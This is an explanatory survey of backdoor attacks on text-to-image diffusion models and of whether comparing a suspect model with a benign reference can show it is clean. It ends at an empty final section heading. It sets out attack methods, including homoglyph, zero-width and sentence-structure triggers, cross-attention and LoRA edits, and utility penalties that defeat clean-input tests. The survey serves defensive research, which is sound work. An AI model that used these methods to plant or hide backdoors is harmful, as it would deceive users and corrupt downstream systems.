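# Can a text-to-image model be verified to behave like a benign one when no backdoor trigger is present?

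## What is a backdoor in a text-to-image model?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion and many similar systems are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until an image is left. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into such a model. The model draws what ordinary prompts describe, but when its input contains a trigger, it draws what the attacker wanted, called the target. The trigger can be a certain word, character or phrase in the prompt, or in some attacks a pattern in the noise.

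A backdoored model produces ordinary pictures from ordinary prompts, so casual testing reveals little. A defender could compare the suspect model with a benign reference on clean inputs. A benign reference is a model the defender trusts to have no backdoor, and clean inputs are prompts and starting noise that contain no trigger. How much this comparison could establish depends on how text-to-image models make pictures and where attackers interfere with them.

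### From prompt to picture

Most backdoor research uses Stable Diffusion, which has three main parts: a text encoder, a denoiser and an image autoencoder (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*).

The text encoder first splits the prompt into words and word fragments, looks each one up in a fixed dictionary, and converts them into a list of vectors called the text embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The program also generates the starting noise, an array of random numbers. This array is much smaller than the finished picture because Stable Diffusion works in a compressed "latent" space and converts to pixels only at the end.

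What the denoiser does with the noise follows from its training. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the standard scheme: take a training image $x_0$ and mix it with noise $\epsilon$ to a degree that depends on the step $t$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ rises, so that at the last step practically nothing but noise remains. In a text-to-image model the network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the step number and the text embedding $c$. It learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$. Generation runs the other way. The network predicts the noise in the current array, the program subtracts part of it, and the two repeat this until the array is clean. Early diffusion models took about 1,000 steps;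 later samplers skip many of them, at some cost in quality. The first steps settle the layout of the picture and the last ones its details.

To tie the picture more closely to the words, the program makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $s\ge 1$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big).$$

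The words enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, describe in some detail. Each region of the half-finished image yields a query vector, a row of $Q$. Two learned weight matrices turn the text embedding into keys, $K=W_kc$, and values, $V=W_vc$. The layer then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

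where $d_k$ is the length of a query vector. The result is, for every region, a weighted average of the words' values, with more weight on the words whose keys fit that region's query. Laid out over the picture, the weights of one word form its cross-attention map. For "boat" one would expect a bright patch where the boat is taking shape. Once the last step is done, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent array into pixels.

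All the randomness in this process comes from a random number generator, and the user can fix its starting point with a seed. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes the finished image as a function of the prompt $y$ and the noise $\epsilon$, $w=M(y,\epsilon)$. The same model, prompt and seed produce the same picture, or nearly the same. The *Reproducibility* guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, describes repeating a result across releases and platforms "within a certain tolerance range". PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), which covers the underlying software, warns that a processor (CPU) and a graphics card (GPU) may give different results even with identical seeds. The two use different random number generators, which is why Hugging Face recommends drawing the noise on the CPU. Matrix multiplication is also less deterministic on a GPU. A seed-by-seed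 comparison of two models therefore has to allow a small tolerance, since two identical copies of one model can fail a test of exact equality.

### Where the backdoor sits

In the same notation, a backdoored model $\hat M$ satisfies $\hat M(y,\epsilon)\approx M(y,\epsilon)$ on clean inputs and produces the attacker's target on triggered ones. Attackers deliberately aim for both behaviours. Lin and colleagues' single formula for the known attacks includes a term that penalises any distance between the two models' images on clean inputs. The attacks differ mainly in which part of the model they alter to produce these behaviours.

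*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) alters only the text encoder. Its best-known trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter to a human reader but has a different character code. In one example, replacing the Latin letter with the Cyrillic one makes the model draw the singer Rick Astley instead of boats on a lake. The altered encoder gives any prompt containing the trigger nearly the same embedding as a hidden description, and the unaltered denoiser draws that description. Emojis, acronyms and ordinary words can also serve as triggers.

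EvilEdit changes the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers and leaves the encoder unchanged. Wang and colleagues edited them so that "beautiful cat" yields nearly the same keys and values as "gun". The prompt "A photo of a beautiful cat" then produces an image of a gun, while the edit preserves the meanings of "beautiful" and "cat" as separate words. It changes 2.2% of the model's parameters and needs no training images. A later attack, in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), also targets cross-attention but activates under "semantic trigger conditions", which suggests that the trigger is a meaning rather than one fixed string.

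Zhai and colleagues' attack, BadT2I, puts the backdoor in the denoiser by training it on poisoned pairs, in which a caption with the trigger accompanies the wrong picture. If a prompt for a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella includes the trigger, the model draws a cat in the umbrella instead. The trigger doesn't have to look odd. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against two versions of BadT2I, one triggered by an invisible zero-width character and the other by the sentence "I like this photo."

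An attacker can plant a backdoor with fewer resources through personalisation, the popular practice of teaching a model a new concept, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, supplied photographs that did not match the words, so that "beautiful car" came to mean a particular Chow Chow. One version of the attack adds a new word to the text encoder's dictionary and leaves the denoiser unchanged. If the prompt does not contain that word, its vector never reaches the denoiser and the target cannot appear. The other version retrains the denoiser on a phrase made of existing words. It is less reliable because the old and new meanings compete, and the triggered prompt sometimes produces the old one. The new-word version is a problem for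 anyone who hopes to certify a model by comparing it with the original. If the new entry is the only change, both models compute exactly the same thing on clean prompts, so no test on those prompts can detect the backdoor.

A backdoor can also be distributed separately from the model, in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adjusts a model's weights without replacing them. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in a LoRA using a method they call MasqLoRA. With the file loaded, the prompt "a car" produces a car, but "a cool car" produces a cat. Making a small file treat such similar prompts so differently is hard. When they simply trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on poisoned examples, the trigger worked 5.4% of the time, compared with 99.8% for their full method. Because a LoRA is supposed to change what the model draws, the base model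 alone is the wrong benign reference to compare it with.

### What the trigger produces

Lin and colleagues sort backdoor targets into five types. The crudest is a fixed image. In one of their tests, the words "latte coffee" produce the same preset picture of a cat every time. A patch target keeps the scene but adds a small preset image in one corner. If a prompt asks for a dog, object replacement might put a cat in its place, while object addition might keep the dog and add a zebra beside it. A style target keeps everything in the scene but changes how it is rendered, for example as a black-and-white photograph.

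These differences matter for detecting a backdoor. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlackMirror* that only the fixed-image type gives a constant result. When the backdoor swaps an object or adds a patch or style, triggered pictures can vary as much as clean ones, and only the new object, patch or style recurs.

The trigger can be in the starting noise instead of the text. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, two of the earliest attacks on diffusion models, put it there, in models that take no prompt. A clean input therefore has to mean a prompt together with its starting noise.

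### Who attacks, and what a defender can see

Few people train text-to-image models themselves, because training takes enormous datasets and a great deal of computing. Individuals and companies instead download finished models from sharing sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, fine-tune someone else's model on their own pictures, or pay an outside firm to do the training. In each case, someone else controls the weights for a time. Lyu and colleagues note that a single popular LoRA on Civitai can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, and that the main sharing sites generally don't audit such files specifically for backdoors. In the usual threat model, the attacker can change the weights at will but does not know what the victims will type.

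The trigger still has to be included in a prompt. A user may type it by chance, which is likely if it is an everyday phrase such as "beautiful cat". Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious prompt-writing tool could add it by swapping in a character or a word. The user may also be the attacker. Zhai and colleagues mention a trigger that lets someone get round a filter against pornography. Inoffensive pictures can cause harm too. Wang and colleagues describe a model that draws speed-limit signs when a user asks for stop signs. If an engineer adds those pictures to the training data of a traffic-sign recogniser without looking at them, the recogniser can learn to confuse the two signs on the road.

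Some hidden behaviours are harmless or even useful. Owners can plant one as a watermark to show later that a copied model is theirs, and Struppek and colleagues propose using the same technique to make an encoder forget phrases connected with nudity or violence. A hidden trigger therefore shows that someone tampered with the model, but not why they did it.

Defenders differ in what they can inspect. With white-box access, which anyone who downloads a model has, a defender can read the weights and internal activations, including cross-attention maps. Li, Liu and colleagues assume this kind of access, plus a limited set of benign prompts and no prior knowledge of the backdoor. With black-box access, a defender sees only prompts and images, as when a company rents a model through an online service. *BlackMirror*, by Li and colleagues, assumes black-box access but lets the defender know which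 types of attack exist. Neither kind of access includes a benign reference, so a defender who wants one for comparison has to get it elsewhere.

Defenders also have two different tasks. Prompt-level detection, which papers often call "input-level", checks at run time whether an incoming prompt contains a trigger. Model-level scanning checks, before anyone uses a model, whether it contains any backdoor. The scanner is not given a triggered prompt, so it must either find one or detect some other trace of tampering. Usage varies between papers, and Lin and colleagues, for example, use "model-level" for defences that remove a backdoor.

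### How researchers score attacks and detectors

Three measures describe how well a model behaves on clean inputs. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two pools of images, which may come from two models or from a model and a camera. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector, and FID combines the gap between the two pools' means $\mu$ with the mismatch between their covariances $\Sigma$:

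$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Lower is better, and because the measure pools everything, it gives no information about any single prompt.

LPIPS uses the internal features of a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. To compare a backdoored model with a clean one, Lin and colleagues give both models the same clean prompt and the same noise, then compute LPIPS between the two resulting images. A low value means the models behave alike. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, as the cosine similarity of the vectors that CLIP assigns to each. Higher is better, and papers usually multiply the score by 100.

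The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target. Another model usually judges whether an image shows the target, and the choice of that model can change the rate substantially. Lin and colleagues measured EvilEdit's rate for turning dogs into cats at 37.1% with a standard image classifier and 61.1% with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues had reported rates of up to 100% in their own tests.

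For prompt-level detectors, precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. Precision depends heavily on how common triggers are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of triggered prompts and 5% of benign ones. Its precision is about 95% on an even mix, such as the 1,000 benign and 1,000 triggered prompts that Li, Liu and colleagues drew for each attack, but falls below 2% if one prompt in a thousand contains a trigger.

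AUROC avoids this dependence. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. It also uses no threshold, but a defender who wants to block prompts has to pick one, and may have no triggered examples to pick it with.

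## What would it mean for a model to match a benign one?

LPIPS at a shared seed and FID over a pool of images are both used to measure clean behaviour, but they test different claims. A suspect model can match a benign reference image by image, only in the distribution of images it generates for each prompt, or only in the overall distribution of its output. A certificate has to specify which kind of match it covers, on which prompts, and against which reference.

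### Three kinds of match

Let $M$ be the benign reference and $\hat M$ the suspect model, and describe each image by a vector, either its pixels or the features that a recognition network extracts from it. A same-seed match at prompt $y$ means that the two models give nearly the same image from the same starting noise:

$$S(y)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|M(y,\epsilon)-\hat M(y,\epsilon)\|^2\le\tau,$$

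where $\tau$ is the tolerance. A per-prompt match ignores which seed produced which image. Write $P_y$ and $\hat P_y$ for the two models' distributions of images for prompt $y$ over random noise, and $W$ for the Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average squared distance that any pairing of the two sets of images can achieve. The requirement is $W(P_y,\hat P_y)\le\tau$. A population match ignores the prompts as well. It pools the images over prompts drawn from some distribution $D$ and requires $W(P_D,\hat P_D)\le\tau$.

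Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance*, proved how the three distances are ordered:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\,S(y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_y\,W(P_y,\hat P_y)\;\ge\;W(P_D,\hat P_D).$$

A same-seed match implies a per-prompt match, which implies a population match, because each distance allows more ways to pair the images than the one before. A shared seed fixes the pairs. The per-prompt distance allows any pairing of images from the same prompt, and the pooled distance also allows pairing across prompts. Each distance is a minimum over the allowed pairings, so allowing more pairings cannot increase it.

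None of these implications holds in reverse, as an example with two prompts and two seeds shows. Suppose half the users ask for "a dog" and half for "a cat", and the benign model generates a brown animal from seed 1 and a white one from seed 2.

| Suspect model | Same-seed | Per-prompt | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the same images with tiny pixel differences | match | match | match |
| Draws white from seed 1 and brown from seed 2 | no match | match | match |
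| Draws cats for "a dog" and dogs for "a cat" | no match | no match | match |
| Draws cats for both prompts | no match | no match | no match |

The dog and cat swap passes the pooled test only because the prompts are evenly split. If 70% of users asked for dogs, the share of dogs in the pool would fall from 70% to 30%. Real attacks are rarely so symmetrical. *Nightshade* (2023) describes data poisoning that makes a model draw cats when the prompt contains "dog", but not the reverse. This would show clearly in a pool made of dog and cat prompts, but if only one prompt in a thousand mentioned a dog, only 0.1% of the images in the pool would change.

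Averaging can hide the same failure in a test that goes prompt by prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 gives completely wrong images, at a distance of 1, and all the others match exactly, the average distance is 0.0001. A useful certificate therefore has to limit the share of prompts that fail:

$$\Pr_{y\sim D}\big[\,W(P_y,\hat P_y)>\tau\,\big]\le\delta.$$

If $B$ is the largest possible squared distance between two images, this also keeps the pooled distance below $\tau+\delta B$.

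Some measures fall between a population match and a per-prompt match. The Fréchet joint distance, from *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019), attaches a vector for the prompt to each image's vector before comparing the pools, so a cat drawn for "a dog" no longer counts as equivalent to a cat drawn for "a cat". Soloveitchik and colleagues showed that a joint Wasserstein distance equals the pooled distance when the prompt has no weight, and approaches the average per-prompt distance as that weight grows. Their conditional version of FID estimates the per-prompt distance directly, but it assumes that the average image vector varies linearly with the prompt vector and that the spread is the same for every prompt. A score of zero means only that the means, the covariances and the correlations between prompt and image agree, so two models could score zero and still differ on particular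 prompts.

A per-prompt match matters most to users, since few of them care which seed gives the brown dog. A same-seed match is more than they need, but it is convenient to test because one pair of images per seed is enough for a meaningful comparison. Such matches may also be more common than one would expect. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures often produce nearly identical images from the same noise, if they were trained on the same data and the sampler adds no randomness. Its reproducibility score is the probability that a copy-detection network rates such a pair above 0.6 in similarity, estimated from 10,000 noise samples. Much of this evidence comes from small models that take no prompt and were trained on the tiny photographs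 of the CIFAR-10 dataset. It also concerns models that share their training data, and a suspect model from a sharing site has often had extra training.

### Which model should serve as the reference?

The obvious reference for a fine-tuned model is its base model, but even benign fine-tuning changes far more than the concept it is meant to teach. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) taught Stable Diffusion ten new concepts, including a lamp, a cat and a lighthouse, training a separate model for each on about five photographs. They ran the base and tuned models with the same seeds on 10,000 user-written prompts from DiffusionDB. Most of these prompts had nothing to do with the new concepts, yet almost all the images changed to some degree. Some changed only in colour or detail, but in the worst cases the content,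 colours and composition were all different and the image no longer fitted the prompt.

The same team also used the models as image classifiers by checking which class name best helped the denoiser predict the noise added to a photograph. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a popular personalisation method, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.6% to 75.9%. In the worst-affected class of a flower dataset, it fell by 64 percentage points. The team found similar shifts in the images from models altered to forget nudity and from models compressed to use less computing power. DreamBooth also had a similar effect on newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Almost any change to the weights makes a model differ from its base model, so such a difference is poor evidence of a backdoor.

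A close match to the original model is also weak evidence that a model is benign. Laria and colleagues reduced drift during fine-tuning by penalising differences between the tuned model's noise predictions and the original's. Attackers use the same kind of penalty to preserve clean behaviour. A careful attacker could therefore produce a model closer to the original than one a hobbyist fine-tunes on five pictures of a lamp.

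An unaltered model does not get an FID of zero against itself when the seeds differ. For each of 19 prompts, Laria and colleagues compared sets of 1,000 images. Two sets from the same base model had an average FID of 31.3, against 46.0 between the base and the DreamBooth models. The models with the drift penalty scored 29.1, so by FID they were closer to the base than the base was to itself. A related measure called KID (kernel inception distance), which small samples do not inflate in the same way, was 0.01 for the base against itself, 1.41 for the DreamBooth models and 0.27 for the models with the drift penalty. Any tolerance on FID has to allow for the base model's score against itself, or it will reject the base model too.

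A defender without the base model may have a sibling, meaning another fine-tune of the same base. Comparing two siblings directly is harder to interpret because each has drifted in its own way. From the same seed, the version tuned on a lighthouse and the version tuned on a bicycle can draw different makes of car against different backgrounds. Siblings are probably more useful as a group, because their distances from one another give some idea of how much drift is normal. But like the base model, they can fail as a reference if the attacker planted the backdoor in the base. The siblings may then carry it too, and comparing them would show nothing unusual. Backdoors can survive fine-tuning. The attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* still succeeded more than 90% of the time after further training on clean data.

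Often the defender has no benign model to compare against. In *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, Jha, Aravindan and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the loss between the original and backdoored models' outputs on a clean prompt stays below a small threshold. This is a sound description of what the attacker achieved, but they assume that the defender lacks the original model's weights, so their defender cannot check it.

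### Judging a model by its behaviour alone

Without a reference model for comparison, a model can still be judged by its behaviour. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) define functional cleanliness for image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. A classifier is clean if it performs the intended task on clean inputs and no attacker-planted trigger can steer it. Any classifier that gives the same label as a clean one on every input is therefore also clean, whatever its weights.

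Choudhary and colleagues had to define what counts as benign because nobody can say what the weights of a clean pretrained model should be. Training runs differ, and there is no standard distribution to compare a suspect model with. They built one by taking a benign classifier and adding a small amount of random noise to some of its weights. A classifier scores every possible label and returns the one with the highest score, so the noise can't change the label if the top score leads by more than the noise can shift it. Under this margin condition, every noisy copy gives the same labels as the original, and any sound detector must pass them all. Their proof that a backdoored model can be hard to tell from these copies depends on this step.

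A small change in a classifier's weights can leave its output unchanged, because it returns only the label with the highest score. A text-to-image model returns the whole array of numbers, so a small change in its weights will generally change some pixels. The test then has to be "nearly the same output on every input" instead of "the same output on every input". This is a weaker test because closeness, unlike equality, doesn't carry over from one model to the next. A hundred small edits can turn a benign model into a backdoored one, even if each version is within tolerance of the one before it. A defender who judges images by closeness therefore again needs a fixed reference to compare every suspect model with.

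There is also no single correct image for a prompt. We can count a classifier's mistakes, such as labelling a dog as a cat, without comparing it to a second model. But thousands of different pictures would fit the prompt "a dog", and the intended behaviour is a distribution over them. A CLIP score can check that a dog appears, but not that the model draws the right variety of dogs or that the scene contains nothing it shouldn't.

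Functional cleanliness requires both good behaviour on ordinary inputs and the absence of a working trigger. A match with a benign model on clean prompts addresses only the first requirement.

### Which prompts are clean?

An attacker can define a clean prompt as one without the trigger, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot use that definition to list the clean prompts. The defender also cannot usefully define clean prompts as those on which the model and its reference agree, because every model would then match its reference on clean prompts, including a badly backdoored one.

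A more workable approach is to fix the distribution $D$ before testing, for instance the prompts in DiffusionDB or a company's own logs, and to make the claim about $D$ whether or not some of its prompts contain a trigger. If the sample includes one, the test may fail, as a defender should want. However, the certificate covers only prompts like those in $D$, and a model with a trigger that is rare in $D$ can still pass because the test allows a share $\delta$ of failures.

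Ordinary-word triggers show why a definition based on $D$ is better than trying to remove suspicious prompts first. Li, Liu and colleagues tested triggers including "beautiful cat", "cool car" and "I like this photo", which nobody screening prompts by eye would remove. A collection that a defender believes is benign could contain all three, and a detector trained on it might learn to treat the backdoor as normal. The attacker regards "a photo of a beautiful cat" as a triggered prompt, but for the user it is a plain request that the model gets wrong, and a definition based on $D$ counts it as an error.

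A trigger can also be a sentence structure, and then no list of forbidden words will separate triggered prompts from clean ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, measured how often different grammatical patterns occur in DiffusionDB and chose a rare one. "The cat on the roof stares at traffic" follows their example pattern. They made clean training prompts by swapping, adding or deleting words in triggered sentences, so "The cat on the roof quietly stares at traffic" would count as clean even though it means almost the same thing. Because real users seldom write the chosen pattern, a test on DiffusionDB prompts is unlikely to include it.

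When the trigger is a meaning, even the attacker cannot set an exact boundary between prompts that activate the backdoor and prompts that don't. The semantic attack described earlier responds to a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that prompts missing the scene still produced the target 17.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 30.0% on the larger SDXL. With the subject missing, the rates were 7.0% and 37.8%. Unrelated prompts never triggered it. The attacker can partly control how often incomplete prompts activate the backdoor. On v1.5, they did so 77.8% of the time without a training term that discourages accidental activation, compared with 3.0% at the attackers' preferred setting.

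Rates like these make "triggered" a matter of degree. If a prompt produces the target on 18% of seeds, a defender who generates one image from it will miss the problem 82% of the time, and calling the prompt clean would be mostly right. The per-prompt match doesn't require classifying the prompt, because it measures how far the distribution of images has moved.

Poisoning can also work without a special trigger. In the *Nightshade* example, it affects the everyday word "dog". If "dog" counts as a trigger, no prompt about dogs counts as clean, so the model passes a test on clean prompts even though it draws a cat whenever someone asks for a dog. Fixing $D$ in advance avoids this, since any reasonable sample of everyday prompts will mention dogs.

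In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) removed the trigger altogether. They blended logos into training images, and models trained on those images drew the logos even when the prompt didn't mention them. Because nothing activates this hidden behaviour, it is not a backdoor in the usual sense, and comparing models on ordinary prompts ought to reveal it. Whether it does depends on the distance measure and the reference model. A logo of 32 by 32 pixels covers 0.4% of a 512 by 512 image, so even if every one of those pixels changed from black to white, the average change over the image would be about 1 brightness level out of 255. One of the scores that Zhang and colleagues used counts two images as a match when the average difference is below 15, so the logo would be far too small to prevent a match. The CLIP score is unlikely to help either, because Jang and colleagues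 found that image quality and agreement with the prompt did not suffer. The fairest reference would be the same model trained on the same pictures without the logos, which a defender is unlikely to have.

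## How closely do backdoored models match clean ones in tests?

Most backdoored text-to-image models score about as well as the originals on ordinary prompts. Attackers train for this, so a defender who measures clean behaviour is often measuring something the attacker has already optimised.

### The penalty for drifting

Lin and colleagues write the known attacks as a single minimisation problem:

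$$\min_{\hat M}\;\alpha L_{\text{text}}+\beta L_{\text{noise}}+\gamma L_{\text{utility}}.$$

The first two terms shrink as the backdoored model $\hat M$ gets better at producing the target from a trigger in the text or in the starting noise. The third term, the utility term, deals with clean inputs:

$$L_{\text{utility}}=\sum_{y,\epsilon}\|\hat M(y,\epsilon)-M(y,\epsilon)\|^2.$$

The formula sums the squared difference between the backdoored model's image and the original model's image over each clean prompt $y$ and starting noise $\epsilon$. This is the same-seed distance without the averaging, so it corresponds to the strictest of the three kinds of match.

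The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the attacker's priorities. In Lin and colleagues' classification, BadT2I gives the backdoor and clean behaviour equal weights of 0.5. Rickrolling gives clean behaviour ten times the weight of the backdoor.

Generating a finished image takes many denoising steps, so attackers often penalise differences in intermediate quantities that take less computation. Struppek and colleagues compare the text embeddings from the altered and original encoders on clean prompts, with 128 of these and 32 triggered prompts in each training batch. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares keys and values in the cross-attention layers, and only on incomplete fragments of the trigger sentences. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, split a backdoor between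 the text encoder and the denoiser, so that it works only when a user combines the two altered parts. They penalise changes in the encoder's embeddings and in the denoiser's noise predictions. Small errors in any of these quantities can still change the final image, so we should expect the backdoored model's images to be close to the clean model's but not identical.

Strengthening a backdoor can worsen a model's clean behaviour. Lin and colleagues raised the share of poisoned training data from 10% to 90% for BadDiffusion, one of the noise-trigger attacks. The error in reproducing the target image fell from 0.02 to about 0.0000025, but the FID on clean inputs worsened from 18.21 to 26.54. TrojDiff, a similar attack, showed no such trade-off, and its FID stayed between 19.3 and 19.8 throughout.

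### Five attacks on the same model

For their main comparison of object-replacement attacks, Lin and colleagues backdoored Stable Diffusion v1.5 in five ways, each meant to replace dogs with cats. They took test prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with captions, and generated 10,000 images for FID and LPIPS. They used 1,000 captions for the CLIP score. The last column gives the share of triggered prompts for which GPT-4o found a cat in the image.

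| Attack | What it alters | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (target prompt) | text encoder | 19.25 | 0.1745 | 27.02 | 96.8% |
| BadT2I | denoiser | 17.95 | 0.2133 | 27.30 | 40.3% |
| Textual inversion | one new dictionary entry | 18.44 | 0.0055 | 27.36 | 88.7% |
| DreamBooth | denoiser | 38.25 | 0.5877 | 24.37 | 51.3% |
| EvilEdit | cross-attention weights | 17.67 | 0.1783 | 27.32 | 61.1% |

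Textual inversion and DreamBooth are the new-word and retraining versions of the personalisation attack by Huang and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues give no scores for the clean model, but textual inversion is a rough substitute because it should leave the images from clean prompts unchanged. Its LPIPS of 0.0055 is consistent with this, as small numerical differences between runs could plausibly explain it. The clean model's FID in this set-up is therefore probably about 18.4 and its CLIP score about 27.4. Compared with that estimated FID, those of BadT2I and EvilEdit are slightly better and Rickrolling's is slightly worse.

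All three have an LPIPS of about 0.2, so their images differ from the originals with the same seed. DreamBooth is the only one of the five that a simple quality check would catch. Lin and colleagues conclude from the personalisation results that attackers do better to change fewer weights, but the training settings may also matter. They trained DreamBooth for 2,000 steps at the same learning rate as textual inversion, although DreamBooth adjusts far more weights. Fewer steps or a lower learning rate might have kept it closer to the original.

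The target also affects how well clean behaviour survives. When Lin and colleagues used BadT2I to turn pictures black and white, its LPIPS on clean prompts was 0.2219 and its FID 19.00. When they used it to add a patch in the corner, the scores were worse, at 0.3099 and 21.34, even though this version had only 2,000 training steps instead of 8,000. A second patch attack, BiBadDiff, did far worse, with an FID of 105.20 and a CLIP score of 13.87. Lin and colleagues suggest that it copes badly with detailed prompts, because its original tests used a small classification dataset and prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name. Another possible reason is that BiBadDiff only mislabels training images and leaves the training objective unchanged, so it has no utility term to preserve clean behaviour.

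GPT-4o also listed the objects and details in each clean prompt and checked how many appeared in the image. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the DreamBooth model got 70.9% of them right, and the other four got between 83.0% and 84.3%. On version 2.0, Rickrolling, BadT2I and textual inversion rose to about 85%, while EvilEdit fell to 76.6%. The table gives the same figure for EvilEdit under a different measure, so it may be a copying error. If it is correct, an attack that preserves clean behaviour on one version of a model can damage it on the next.

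### Comparisons with a clean baseline

Struppek and colleagues measured an FID of 17.05 for a clean model, Stable Diffusion v1.4. This score is not a reliable substitute for the clean baseline missing from Lin and colleagues' results, because the two teams used different model versions and different samples of captions, which is enough to shift FID by more than most of these backdoors do. Compared with this score, all five of Lin and colleagues' attacks would appear to have made the model worse, including textual inversion, which changed hardly any images.

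*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* applies the same test to a clean Stable Diffusion v1.5 model and to versions backdoored by seven attacks, using 5,000 MS-COCO captions to compute FID.

| Model | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.49 | 0.00 | 26.44 |
| VillanDiffusion | 24.48 | 0.67 | 26.45 |
| Personalisation | 24.43 | 0.47 | 25.15 |
| Rickrolling | 24.81 | 0.18 | 26.92 |
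| EvilEdit | 24.21 | 0.19 | 26.82 |
| BadT2I | 24.43 | 0.23 | 27.09 |
| Sentence-structure attack | 48.70 | 0.55 | 15.85 |
| Semantic attack | 23.83 | 0.33 | 25.32 |

VillanDiffusion, an extension of BadDiffusion that also works on text-to-image models, shows how badly the scores can disagree. Its FID and CLIP score are each within 0.01 of the clean model's, yet its LPIPS of 0.67 is the highest in the table. For comparison, an experiment in the same paper pruned the semantic attack's model, which means removing part of the network. At a pruning ratio of 0.5, the model was badly damaged, with an FID of 47.53 and a CLIP score of 17.36, and its LPIPS was 0.58. From the same seeds, VillanDiffusion's pictures therefore resemble the clean model's even less than the pruned model's do.

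Only the sentence-structure attack, by Zhang and colleagues, clearly fails on all three scores. The semantic attack's paper attributes this to changes in the text encoder, which can disturb the embeddings of clean prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rickrolling also alters the encoder and its FID rose by only 0.32. The results also come from a rival team's runs of the attack, and different settings might have done less damage.

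Three attacks, Rickrolling, EvilEdit and BadT2I, appear under the same names in both tables, which gives a rough check on the measures. Their LPIPS values differ by less than 0.02 between the two teams, while their FIDs differ by 5.6 to 6.5 points. LPIPS is probably steadier because it averages direct comparisons between pairs of images, while FID depends on the size and make-up of the whole pool of images.

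Jiang and colleagues also include a clean model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, with an FID of 17.12 and a CLIP score of 26.85. Their four fully backdoored versions had FIDs from 17.69 to 18.24 and CLIP scores from 26.17 to 26.50. With only one half of the backdoor installed, the FID was 17.44 or 17.51. These scores are all slightly worse than the clean model's, but the differences are too small to rely on. The paper seems to list one backdoored model twice, with the same kind of trigger, target and attack score, but with an FID of 17.69 in one table and 18.24 in the other. That difference of 0.55 is almost as large as the 0.57 between the clean model and the lower figure.

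The semantic attack's paper also reports results on SDXL, a newer and larger model than v1.5, with six random seeds. The average LPIPS was 0.27, slightly lower than on v1.5. All six backdoored FIDs were worse than the clean model's, at 30.19 to 30.56 against 29.79. On v1.5, all six were better, at 23.44 to 23.87 against 24.49. The backdoor may therefore have a small, consistent effect on the pool of images, but its direction depends on the model. The paper gives only one clean score for each model, so we can't tell how much that score would vary between runs.

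### What FID can hide

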